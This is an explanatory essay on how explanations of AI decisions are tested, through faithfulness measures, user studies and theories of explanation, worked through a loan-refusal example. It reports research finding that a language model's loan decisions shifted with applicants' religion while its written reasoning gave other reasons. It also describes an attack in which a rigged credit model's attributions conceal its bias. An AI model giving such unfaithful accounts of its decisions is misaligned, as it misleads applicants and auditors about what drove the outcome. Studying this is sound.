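# Testing explanations of AI decisions without user studies, and what counts as an explanation

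## What does it mean to test an explanation of an AI decision?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Most modern systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and even their developers often cannot tell why a system gave one answer rather than another. Researchers have developed many methods for producing explanations, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered, a sentence giving a reason, or a "what if" case. Testing an explanation means finding out whether it is true of the system and whether it helps the person who reads it, neither of which can be judged from the explanation alone.

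In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers, approving or rejecting synthetic applications and writing out their reasoning. Two of the applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused one and approved the other. In its written reasoning, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income) as disqualifying when it refused, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved. Neither text gave religion as a reason.

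### Five answers to one applicant

Suppose the refused applicant asks why. The answer could take several forms:

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Here it might be −0.30 for the debt ratio, +0.12 for income and −0.02 for the sentence on religion (invented figures).
- A rationale is the part of the input singled out as the basis of the decision, usually without numbers. The applicant would get back the form with the debt ratio highlighted.
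- A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, used to ask whether the decision would have changed too: with $200 more income, the model would have approved the loan.
- A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. People often treat the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, as an explanation of the same sort.
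- An account of internal workings describes what happened inside the network: which internal signals stood for the debt ratio or for religion, and how they fed into the verdict.

All of these concern one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this local interpretability and give the example of explaining why a particular loan application was rejected. Global interpretability concerns the patterns in a model's behaviour as a whole. Feature attribution is the most common kind of explanation in the research literature, according to a review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. The review sorts explanations more finely, into fourteen types.

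The numbers in an attribution have to come from somewhere. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from an application filled with stand-in values, switches in the applicant's real values one at a time in random order, and records how far the model's output moves at each switch. The number for feature *i* is its average movement:

φᵢ = average over orders of [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where f is the model's output and S is the set of features already switched in. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, applied SHAP to three small language models that estimated whether borrowers on the lending platform LendingClub would repay. With 21 features, four random orders and five stand-in borrowers, they needed about 440 calls to the model to explain a single application.

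Methods do this arithmetic differently, and their results can conflict. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four attribution methods to a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. The patient's body-mass index counted against the prediction according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to another method, integrated gradients. Someone who saw only one of the four charts would have no reason to doubt it.

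### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what caused the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a reader's performance on a stated task, such as catching a wrong decision or reapplying successfully.

Claude's reason for the refusal is plausible, since heavy debt is a common reason to turn someone down, but it is hard to reconcile with an approval at the same ratio. Still, one flipped pair is weak evidence, because any small edit might change the decision on a borderline application in either direction. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore ran paired versions of up to 2,500 applications and counted how many pairs flipped in each direction. If religion had no influence, the two counts should be about equal. Instead,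 the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. The effect is small, and the edits, which another language model wrote, may sometimes have changed more than religion despite a filter meant to catch this. An average also can't show what decided any single case. But the result is good evidence that this model's stated reasons regularly left out something that influenced its decisions.

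A second mismatch is harder to interpret. AlMarri and colleagues asked each of their models whether a higher debt ratio generally helps or hurts the chance of repayment. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, answered that it hurts. But the model's SHAP values turned positive at high ratios, which suggests that heavy debt raised its estimate of the chance of repayment. The researchers reasonably take this as a warning about self-explanations, but SHAP values are not ground truth either. These were computed from a sample of 250 loans with four orders each, and the diabetes case shows how far attribution methods can diverge. At least one of the two accounts is wrong about high ratios, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

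A faithful explanation can look absurd when the model has learned a nonsensical pattern from flawed data. The explanation will include that pattern, and a reader may conclude that the explanation is wrong. For example, most people would assume a clerical error if a letter told the loan applicant that a sentence about religion had tipped the decision. For this reason, Nauta and colleagues warn against judging explanations by eye, since a strange result may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation method.

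A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) imagines a rejected loan applicant who receives SHAP's list of the hundred most important features. Even if every number on the list were right, it would not tell the applicant that $200 more income would have been enough to get the loan. The paper also gives an example of an unfaithful explanation, which names "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant who believed that might stay in a bad job for nothing. Usefulness also depends on the reader. A counterfactual about religion does not help someone who wants to reapply, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs it.

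Faithfulness also concerns the model, not the applicant's finances. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. The second question is about the world, and a model may have got the world wrong or relied on a proxy for the real cause. An explanation can therefore accurately describe how the model reached a bad decision.

### Tests with people and tests without

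Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and later surveys have kept this scheme. The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do their real work. For lending, they imagine a set of discrimination cases in which the system's output has to help a lawyer. Researchers would measure whether lawyers make better decisions with the explanations than without them, and how the explanations compare with ones a human expert wrote for the same purpose.

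Human-grounded evaluation also tests explanations on people, but it simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace experts. A researcher might show them two explanations of the refusal and ask which is better, or give them one explanation and ask them to predict the model's decision. Both levels involve a user study, an experiment in which researchers give people explanations and measure their performance or judgement.

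Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of human participants, such as the length of the explanation or the result of a perturbation test. In a perturbation test, the researcher removes or alters parts of the input and compares the change in output with what the explanation implies. If the debt ratio has the largest attribution, deleting it should change the output more than deleting any other input. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that formal measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used. For instance, preferring shorter explanations makes sense only if people have been shown to understand them better. They also allow formal measures for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experimenting on people would be unethical.

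That condition applies more strongly to usefulness than to faithfulness. Whether the debt ratio affected the output is a fact about the model, and study participants could not establish it by reading the explanation.

Researchers have practical reasons to test explanations without people. User studies take time and money, and often need approval from an ethics board. Trials in real applications are rare for language-processing systems because they are slow and must be designed separately for each application, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for such systems. A single study can also compare only a few methods. Nauta and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test in human experiments.

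Another reason is that participants may favour simple explanations that match their expectations, a worry Nauta and colleagues report. This would penalise a method that reflects the network's behaviour more closely but less tidily. Somebody could also exploit this preference. Rawal and colleagues used German credit data to reproduce an attack on two related attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. The model is rigged to favour men, yet the explanation ranks a harmless feature as the most important. A participant would probably rate that explanation well because the reason it gives seems unobjectionable. Martens and colleagues also warn that a convincing explanation can lead people to follow a wrong output that they might otherwise have questioned.

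Researchers seldom run user studies, and many run no proper test at all. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Some 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. (Rawal and colleagues cite the same review as finding user studies in one paper in seven, which does not match its tally.) Of the papers with a user study, 23% tested with domain experts, or about one in twenty of all the papers. Reliance on anecdote declined over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%. The quantitative evaluations were often narrow. In 73 papers they measured only one property of the explanations, and that property was often plausibility, meaning agreement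 with what people already believed.

A later count found a far lower share. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which they could confirm a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they would have missed papers that mentioned a user study only in the body. Their total also covers far more than papers proposing new methods, so the 22% is the better estimate for new methods at the top conferences. Suh and colleagues also examined the quality of the studies, which the earlier percentages leave out. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, or asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable,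 yes or no. Studies this weak are not obviously better evidence than a good formal measure.

Tests with people and tests without them both rely on simulatability, which is how well someone or something can predict the explained model's outputs when given the explanation. The goal is to predict what the model will decide, even if the model is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and works out what would have to change to get a different one. The simplest score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. A reader who has learned only that Claude refused the loan because of the debt ratio would predict another refusal for the twin application, which has the same ratio, and would be wrong.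 Because the task has a definite right answer, researchers can replace the human reader with another model, called a simulator, and run the test thousands of times.

Two questions remain open. The first is how far researchers can show, without recruiting anyone, that an explanation is true of a model and useful to a reader, and what they can learn only from user studies. The answer matters to the applicant and to the lender, who may have a legal duty to give the applicant reasons. The second question is what makes something an explanation, since philosophers and psychologists have rival theories, and whether the reasoning a machine writes out resembles human thought closely enough for the word "explanation" to mean the same thing.

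## What counts as an explanation?

To test whether an explanation is true of a model, we first need to know what the explanation claims. Philosophers of science have argued about what counts as an explanation since the 1940s, mostly with examples from physics and medicine. In the four accounts that matter most here, an explanation is a derivation from laws, a cause that someone could change, an answer to a particular person's question, or a description of parts and how they work together. We can apply all four to the loan refusal, in which Claude turned down an application, gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved a twin application with the same ratio but a different sentence about religion.

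The choice between these accounts affects how much of the testing requires people. Researchers can test an explanation without people if it only has to stand in the right relation to the model, but if it must also produce understanding in someone, part of the test has to involve people.

### Derivation from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets out the account that most later ones respond to. One of its examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before rising, because the heat reaches the glass first and the expanding glass leaves more room inside. The explanation combines particular facts (the tube is made of glass, the water is hot) with general laws (how much glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat), which together entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

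Hempel and Oppenheim required four things of a sound explanation:

- The description of the event follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include general laws, and the derivation needs them.
- Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
- The premises are true.

They meant the last condition strictly. If new evidence overturns a well-supported explanation, that explanation was never correct, however reasonable it was to accept at the time.

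To explain the refusal in this way, we need a law. Suppose the law is that the model refuses every application with a debt ratio above 43%, and this applicant's ratio is 48% (both figures are invented). The refusal follows from the law and the applicant's ratio. A single approved application with a ratio above 43% would make the explanation false, and the twin application is one. We can find such an application by searching the model's decisions, without asking anyone to read the explanation and react to it.

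Claude's own wording contained no law. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a similar case: a car overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone. They held that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event, had it been available in time. An incomplete explanation may at best indicate a correlation and a direction for further research. Simulatability tests rely on the same link between explaining and predicting. But Hempel did not think the reader mattered to whether something is an explanation. He wanted a concept of explanation that, like mathematical proof, does not depend on who is asking (1965, quoted in Faye 2019, *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*).

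Wesley Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, calls the definition of a law one of the account's most vexing problems, and AI models make it worse. A cut-off that one model learned from its training data is hardly a law of nature, and the next version may not have it. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so a pattern in their decisions may hold only nine times in ten, and one exception would not refute it. Hempel and Oppenheim knew that some explanations use statistical laws, but left them out of their analysis.

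The four conditions are also too easy to meet. The developers of a neural network have all its weights (the numbers set in training) and can calculate its output for any input. If we count the network's whole calculation as the law and the application as the particular fact, the premises are true and the refusal follows from them, leaving randomness aside. Yet this teaches the applicant nothing and the developers little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard it as the central paradox of their field that researchers know every low-level fact about a network and still do not understand its behaviour.

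Finally, a derivation can run in the wrong direction, from effect to cause. Given the position of the sun, we can deduce the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the tower is that tall. Similarly, if a credit score falls by one point for each point of debt ratio, we can work out the ratio from the score, but the score does not explain why the applicant has that much debt.

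### Causes that someone could change

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gets the direction of explanation right by defining causes through interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, provided the change doesn't affect Y by another route. Making the tower taller lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by other means doesn't change the tower. On this view, an explanation describes what would have happened if things had been different. Claude's stated reason becomes the claim that it would have approved the same application with a lower debt ratio, which is false if lowering the ratio doesn't change the decision.

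A dependence that holds in this model today is enough for an explanation. It doesn't have to be a law that covers other models or other years, and the explanation doesn't need an audience. Neural networks are unusually well suited to experiments that test for such a dependence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network, as precisely as they like, and reproduce the experiment perfectly. The main difficulty is changing one thing without changing anything else.

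However, a decision has many causes in Woodward's sense. A lower debt ratio, a smaller loan, a different sentence about religion or different instructions to the model might each have led to approval. Claude's stated reason could therefore be true but leave out the cause an auditor was looking for. A list of everything that would have made a difference would be accurate but nearly useless, so a theory of explanation must also include a criterion for choosing which causes to give.

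### Why this rather than that?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that this depends on what somebody is asking. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and he defines such a question by three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

The topic Pₖ is the fact to be explained, such as "the model refused this application". The contrast-class X is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind, including the topic itself. The relevance relation R specifies what kind of reason the asker wants. An answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if Pₖ is true, every other member of X is false, A is true, and A is the kind of reason R specifies.

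One of van Fraassen's examples shows that whether a fact explains an outcome depends on what the outcome is contrasted with. A mayor has paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Someone who asks why he has paresis may mean why he has it and his brothers do not, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if the conversation has just turned to his country club, where every member has a history of untreated syphilis, the same question means why he has paresis and the other members do not, and it has no answer. Similarly, the debt ratio may explain why Claude refused this loan application and not one with little debt, but it cannot explain why Claude refused this application and not its twin.

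The relevance relation matters just as much. A father asks why the porch light is on, and his son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply sounds impudent because the father presumably wanted to hear that they were expecting company. But if they were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the same reply would be what he needed. Similarly, a rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change, while an engineer may be looking for a fault.

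Van Fraassen thinks that a change of interest can even reverse the direction of an explanation. In his example, a man builds a tower so that its shadow will fall on a certain terrace every evening, and the shadow then explains the tower's height. Similarly, a lender might set a debt cut-off in order to refuse a third of applicants, and the planned refusals would then explain the cut-off. A defender of causal accounts can reply that the builder's intention explains the height, and that this intention came before the tower. Van Fraassen partly concedes this, since he describes the case as a switch from one kind of cause to another, a person's desires.

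Tim Miller applied this line of thought to AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences* (2019), a review of research in philosophy and psychology. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another and expect a few selected causes rather than a complete list. He also described explanation as social, like a conversation in which the explainer considers what the other person already believes. A system that explains a refusal would therefore need to be given, or infer, the alternative the applicant has in mind.

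It is perhaps too easy to check whether such an answer is true. In van Fraassen's theory, the word "because" adds only that A is the sort of thing the asker wanted. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon (1987) objected that if any relation can serve as the relevance relation, any fact can count as an explanation of any other. A lender who believed in astrology could cite the applicant's date of birth to explain the refusal, and the answer would be true as long as the date was right. If van Fraassen rules such relations out, they argued, he has to accept that theories can have an objective explanatory merit beyond fitting the observations, which he denies.

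He does offer criteria for grading answers, such as how probable A is, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. These criteria would count against the astrologer, given sensible background knowledge. But he says he is less confident in this part of the theory, and the background knowledge again depends on who is talking to whom.

This problem has a simple solution for AI explanations, though van Fraassen would probably not have wanted it as a general theory. Anyone testing faithfulness can require that A be something the model's decision depends on, in Woodward's sense. The applicant then chooses the question, and the model's behaviour determines whether the answer is true. Researchers could check answers for a hundred contrasts without recruiting anyone, and would need people only to find out which contrasts applicants care about.

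### Parts and how they work together

We can know that the decision depends on the debt ratio without knowing how the model gets from one to the other. Philosophers often called mechanists, such as William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, hold that explaining a behaviour means describing the parts of the system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a metal rod that expands when heated. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate harder, which pushes them further apart on average and makes the rod longer, whereas "all metals expand when heated" states a law.

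A mechanistic explanation of the refusal might be that one internal signal in the network carries the amount of debt, another carries income, a later part compares them, and the result makes the word "deny" more likely. The explanation is false if the network contains no such signals or reaches the decision by another route. These are facts about the network, so checking them requires access to its internals but not a user study.

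Ayonrinde and Jaburi build their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal workings, on this tradition. A valid explanation in that field must meet four criteria:

- It is model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the larger system of prompts, tools and word selection around it. Reading a model's chain of thought therefore falls outside the field.
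- It is ontic, which means that it refers only to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes from cause to effect step by step without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps.
- It is falsifiable, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

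They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's as well. For example, two lending programs might make the same decisions on every application anyone has tried, though one compares debt with income and the other uses postcodes, which happen to correspond to debt levels in these cases. An explanation in terms of debt and income is behaviourally faithful to both programs on those applications, but explanatorily faithful only to the first.

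In their formal definition, xᵢ stands for the activations at layer *i*, the numbers which that layer of the network computes, and sᵢ for what the explanation implies those numbers should be. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer *i*, for inputs from D.

This formula doesn't include a reader. But a perfect match would require an explanation as detailed as the network, noise included, so somebody has to decide how to measure closeness and how much is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that both choices depend on the purpose. A researcher who wants to steer a model roughly can tolerate more error than one who has to guarantee its safety. Once somebody has made those choices, the comparison itself is a calculation.

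Researchers need a way to tell whether an explanation describes the network's real steps or is just a story that fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from philosophers of science, some of whom hold that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that it would similarly be a miracle if an explanation kept predicting the activations at each layer without being approximately right. The argument is reasonable when the predictions are precise, but it is weaker when the match is looser, because rival explanations can then fit the same activations.

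### Explaining a model by its beliefs and goals

A description of internal signals may also leave out beliefs and desires, which we would mention when explaining a person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "this applicant will default". An attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of 0.7.

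Chalmers argues that finding the concepts inside a model is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He adds that finding the proposition is not enough either, because a system may believe that a certain group is often denied loans, or it may have this as a goal. The same ambiguity affects the finding that Claude approved applicants with a minority religion slightly more often. Claude might have represented them as more likely to repay, or it might have had something like the aim of favouring them, and counting the decisions that flipped does not show which.

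The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a record of a system's most important attitudes over time. For the refusal, part of such a log might read:

- Goal: avoid loans that end in default.
- Judgement (probability 0.7): this applicant will default.
- Action: refuse.

An extended version would also link each entry to the earlier entries that led to it, so that the log would show reasons. Chalmers expects the research to take decades.

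Whether an entry in the log is true depends partly on what the model's internal states represent. Many theories of how mental states get their content rely on two conditions, information and use. On these theories, an internal state represents the risk of default if it varies with that risk and the system uses it accordingly in what it does next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, add that the state must be able to misrepresent. If researchers insert the signal for high risk into a safe application, the model should become more likely to treat the applicant as risky. Researchers can test all three conditions without users. But philosophers have no complete theory of what makes a state a belief or a goal, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about which entries are true.

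Even with such a theory, the network alone might not determine what its states are about. According to a widely held view, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If a different liquid filled the oceans on another planet, someone there exactly like you would mean that liquid by "water". Chalmers suggests either including facts about the environment in the interpretation or limiting the log to content that depends only on internal states.

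Some critics will object that a language model has no mind and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers answers by using a broader notion that does not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not machines reason as people do. Another objection is that everything the network does can already be predicted from its calculations. He replies that such an explanation would be hard for people to follow, would not show why the system acted as it did, and would leave out patterns common to many cases. At least the first of these reasons concerns the human reader, although Chalmers is writing about explanation for researchers and not for the people affected by decisions.

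### Must a simplified explanation be wrong?

Any explanation that a person can follow is much simpler than the network it describes. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, that this is a fatal weakness in the practice of training an opaque model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simple model matched the opaque one on every input, a lender would not need the opaque one, so the simple model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original on 90% of loan applications, it misstates the original's decision on the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in. Even where the two models agree, they may have used different features.

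A 90% agreement rate can also hide important errors. If a model refuses one applicant in ten, the rule "it approves everybody" agrees with the model 90% of the time but is wrong about every refused applicant, and these are the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

Will Fleisher replied in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that science uses false simplifications too. Physicists explain how gases behave with a model in which molecules take up no space, and nobody considers the explanation fraudulent. Faye's more general claim supports Fleisher. He argues that many scientific laws hold only under idealised conditions that never occur, so the laws are true of models and not directly of things. He takes an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which physicists have six ways of treating the same broadening of an atom's spectral lines and choose whichever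 suits the problem.

This reply refutes the claim that a simplified account can never explain. But idealised laws are strictly false, so anyone who accepts them in explanations has to give up Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that the premises be true. Idealised laws may also fail the requirement that an explanation refer only to real things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify idealised accounts separately, as "epistemic" explanations, which may be useful rules of thumb without describing what is there. They do not treat work outside their definition as worthless.

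Two differences also weaken the comparison with physics. Physicists generally know which simplifications they have made and roughly when these start to matter. For example, they know that ignoring the space molecules take up causes errors at high pressure. Someone who fits a simple model to an opaque one does not automatically know where the simple model fails. A lender can also often choose a simpler model, whereas physicists can't replace the gas they are studying with a simpler one. Rudin's practical advice therefore still applies to decisions where a simple model performs about as well as an opaque one, which she believed was more common than most people assumed.

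Her argument also does not cover every explanation. An explanation can leave out most of what the model does and still be true. For example, "A lower debt ratio would have led to approval" describes a tiny part of the model's behavior, but it can be correct. Her objection applies to explanations that claim to imitate the model over a range of cases, as a simplified stand-in model does. Running both models on the same applications shows how large the errors are and where they occur. How much error is acceptable depends on the use. For a single applicant, the average error matters less than whether the explanation is right about that one decision.

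### What understanding adds

In the accounts so far, people help to choose the question, the level of detail and the tolerance for error, but whether the explanation is true depends on the model. Other accounts give people a larger role. Faye treats an explanation as an act of communication in which a speaker tries to fill a gap in what a listener knows. He adapts a formula from the philosopher Matti Sintonen to describe its basic form: S explained to H why *q* by uttering *u* in a problem context P. S utters *u* to change what H believes. In this sense, a description of the model that nobody has communicated would not be an explanation, however accurate it was.

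Faye goes further and separates whether something is an explanation from whether it is true. That makes sense for a historian, who wants to say that scientists once explained things with theories we now reject. It is a poor standard for lenders, because they could meet it with a reason the model never used.

Martens and colleagues also focus on the recipient, defining a good AI explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning the person's own picture of how something behaves. Relying on fit alone is risky for a similar reason, since a false explanation may match the applicant's expectations better than the true one. The definition is more plausible if the explanation must also be faithful, and they do list unfaithfulness among the faults of bad explanations.

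Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine the two requirements by adopting the view that to understand something is to grasp an accurate explanation of it. They add that a good explanation compresses what it describes, as the equation for a pendulum replaces a long table of its positions. The compression also has to be one that people can use, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. Their whole programme depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand whatever is important in a neural network's behaviour, but they give no argument for it. If the conjecture is false, some networks rely on concepts that no human can grasp, and a description could match the activations at every layer without helping anyone understand the network.

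This part of the standard cannot be checked against the model. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanation methods work, distinguishes between the evidence an analyst extracts from a system and what the recipient makes of it. Making the information visible does not guarantee that the recipient understands it, and Zhong calls whether they do an empirical question.

We could call an accurate description that nobody understands either a failed explanation or a true explanation that nobody understood, and the difference is mostly a choice of words. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the sentence about religion changed the decision. Running the model again with a different sentence can show whether that is true, but somebody has to ask the applicant to find out whether they understood it.

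## Does changing the input show whether an explanation is true of the model?

If a letter tells an applicant that the debt ratio decided the refusal, anyone with access to the model can test this by changing the ratio and running the application again. All perturbation tests follow this pattern. They usually compare the probability that the model gives to its original decision, in this case refusal, before and after the change.

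The result of changing the input can be hard to interpret, because a part of the input can matter to a decision in more than one way, and removing it can disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

### Keeping the rationale and removing it

If a rationale is faithful, we might expect the model to reach the same decision from the rationale alone, and to become less confident without it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into measures, where s is the model's score:

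sufficiency = s(full input) − s(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = s(full input) − s(input without the rationale)

Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the model's confidence in its prediction drops little when everything except the rationale is removed. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that confidence drops a lot when the rationale is removed.

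Both measures need a set of words, but a feature attribution gives every word a number. DeYoung and colleagues therefore applied the measures to the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They also scored random rankings, because the size of the drop depends on the model and the dataset as well as the explanation.

They compared several ways of ranking words on seven language datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. One ranking used attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that control how much each word contributes to later steps. Another used LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in output. On a set of commonsense questions, LIME scored 0.223 for comprehensiveness, while attention scored 0.080, barely above the 0.072 of a random ranking. Yet attention agreed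 better with the words people had marked. LIME scored higher than attention for comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, even though attention agreed better with people on five of them. This is fairly direct evidence that plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness, at least if comprehensiveness measures faithfulness well.

### Why the two measures can disagree

Suppose a text has three words, A, B and C, and the model gives these scores to the whole text and to parts of it:

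- ABC: 0.9
- BC: 0.9
- AB: 0.6
- A alone: 0.5
- C alone: 0.3

One explanation names A as the rationale and another names C.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| C | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

A scores higher on sufficiency, but C scores higher on comprehensiveness because B makes up for the loss of A. With A removed, B and C together still score 0.9, so A seems to contribute nothing. Removing B as well lowers the score to 0.3. On its own, C supports the decision less than A does, but nothing else in the text can fully replace C.

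Real inputs often contain such back-ups. A loan application might state a debt ratio of 48% and also list monthly debt payments of $2,400 and a monthly income of $5,000. Even if debt contributed to the refusal, deleting the ratio may leave the decision unchanged, because the model can get the same information from the other two figures.

Neither measure is wrong here. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a rationale leaves its claim ambiguous. "Because of A" can mean that A was enough for the decision or that the decision depended on A, and in our example the first reading fits A better than the second. They conclude that the choice of measure has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation, because measuring more carefully won't make the two agree.

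### Testing a whole list of numbers

A feature attribution makes a more detailed claim than a rationale, because its numbers can be read as predictions of how far the score will move. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests them on that reading:

infidelity = average over changes of [ predicted change − observed change ]²

The predicted change is the sum of the attributions for whatever the tester removed. Suppose an explanation attributes 0.4 to word A and 0.1 to word C, and the tester removes each word separately. Removing A should lower the score by 0.4 but doesn't change it, and removing C should lower it by 0.1 but lowers it by 0.3. The squared gaps are 0.16 and 0.04, so the infidelity is their average, 0.10. Attributions of 0 for A and 0.3 for C would have an infidelity of 0, the best possible score.

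That perfect score depends on which changes the tester tried. If the tester removes A and B together, the model's score falls by 0.6. The first attribution predicts exactly that drop if it gives B 0.2, and the second does so only if it gives B the full 0.6.

A cruder check is whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score on the real input and its score on a stand-in input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that some methods always pass this check because they are built to produce the right sum. SHAP is one of them, and its attributions would still have the right total if you swapped the ones for income and religion.

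With images, researchers more often plot curves. For a deletion curve, they remove pixels from most to least important and record the model's score at each step. If the ranking is right, the score should fall early, so a small area under the curve is good. For an insertion curve, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the most important pixels first, and a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

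Curves with very different shapes can have similar areas. If we delete the three words in the order A, B, C, the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. In the order C, B, A, they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The first set of scores stays flat and then drops steeply, while the second declines more steadily, but their averages are 0.70 and 0.67.

These measures can also disagree with each other. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and three attributions for the same output. Infidelity ranked the first attribution best, sufficiency the second and comprehensiveness the third. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur in practice. Even so, showing that a method is "more faithful" on one of these measures does not show that it would do better on another.

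### Inputs the model has never seen

In the calculations above, we assumed that the score on a partial text shows how much the missing words mattered. But a text with missing words is unlike almost anything in the model's training data. If we delete the debt ratio from a loan application, the form is incomplete, and a model may reject incomplete forms whatever the applicant's debts. The score would then change partly because the form is incomplete.

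Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and it classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information for most of the original accuracy, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

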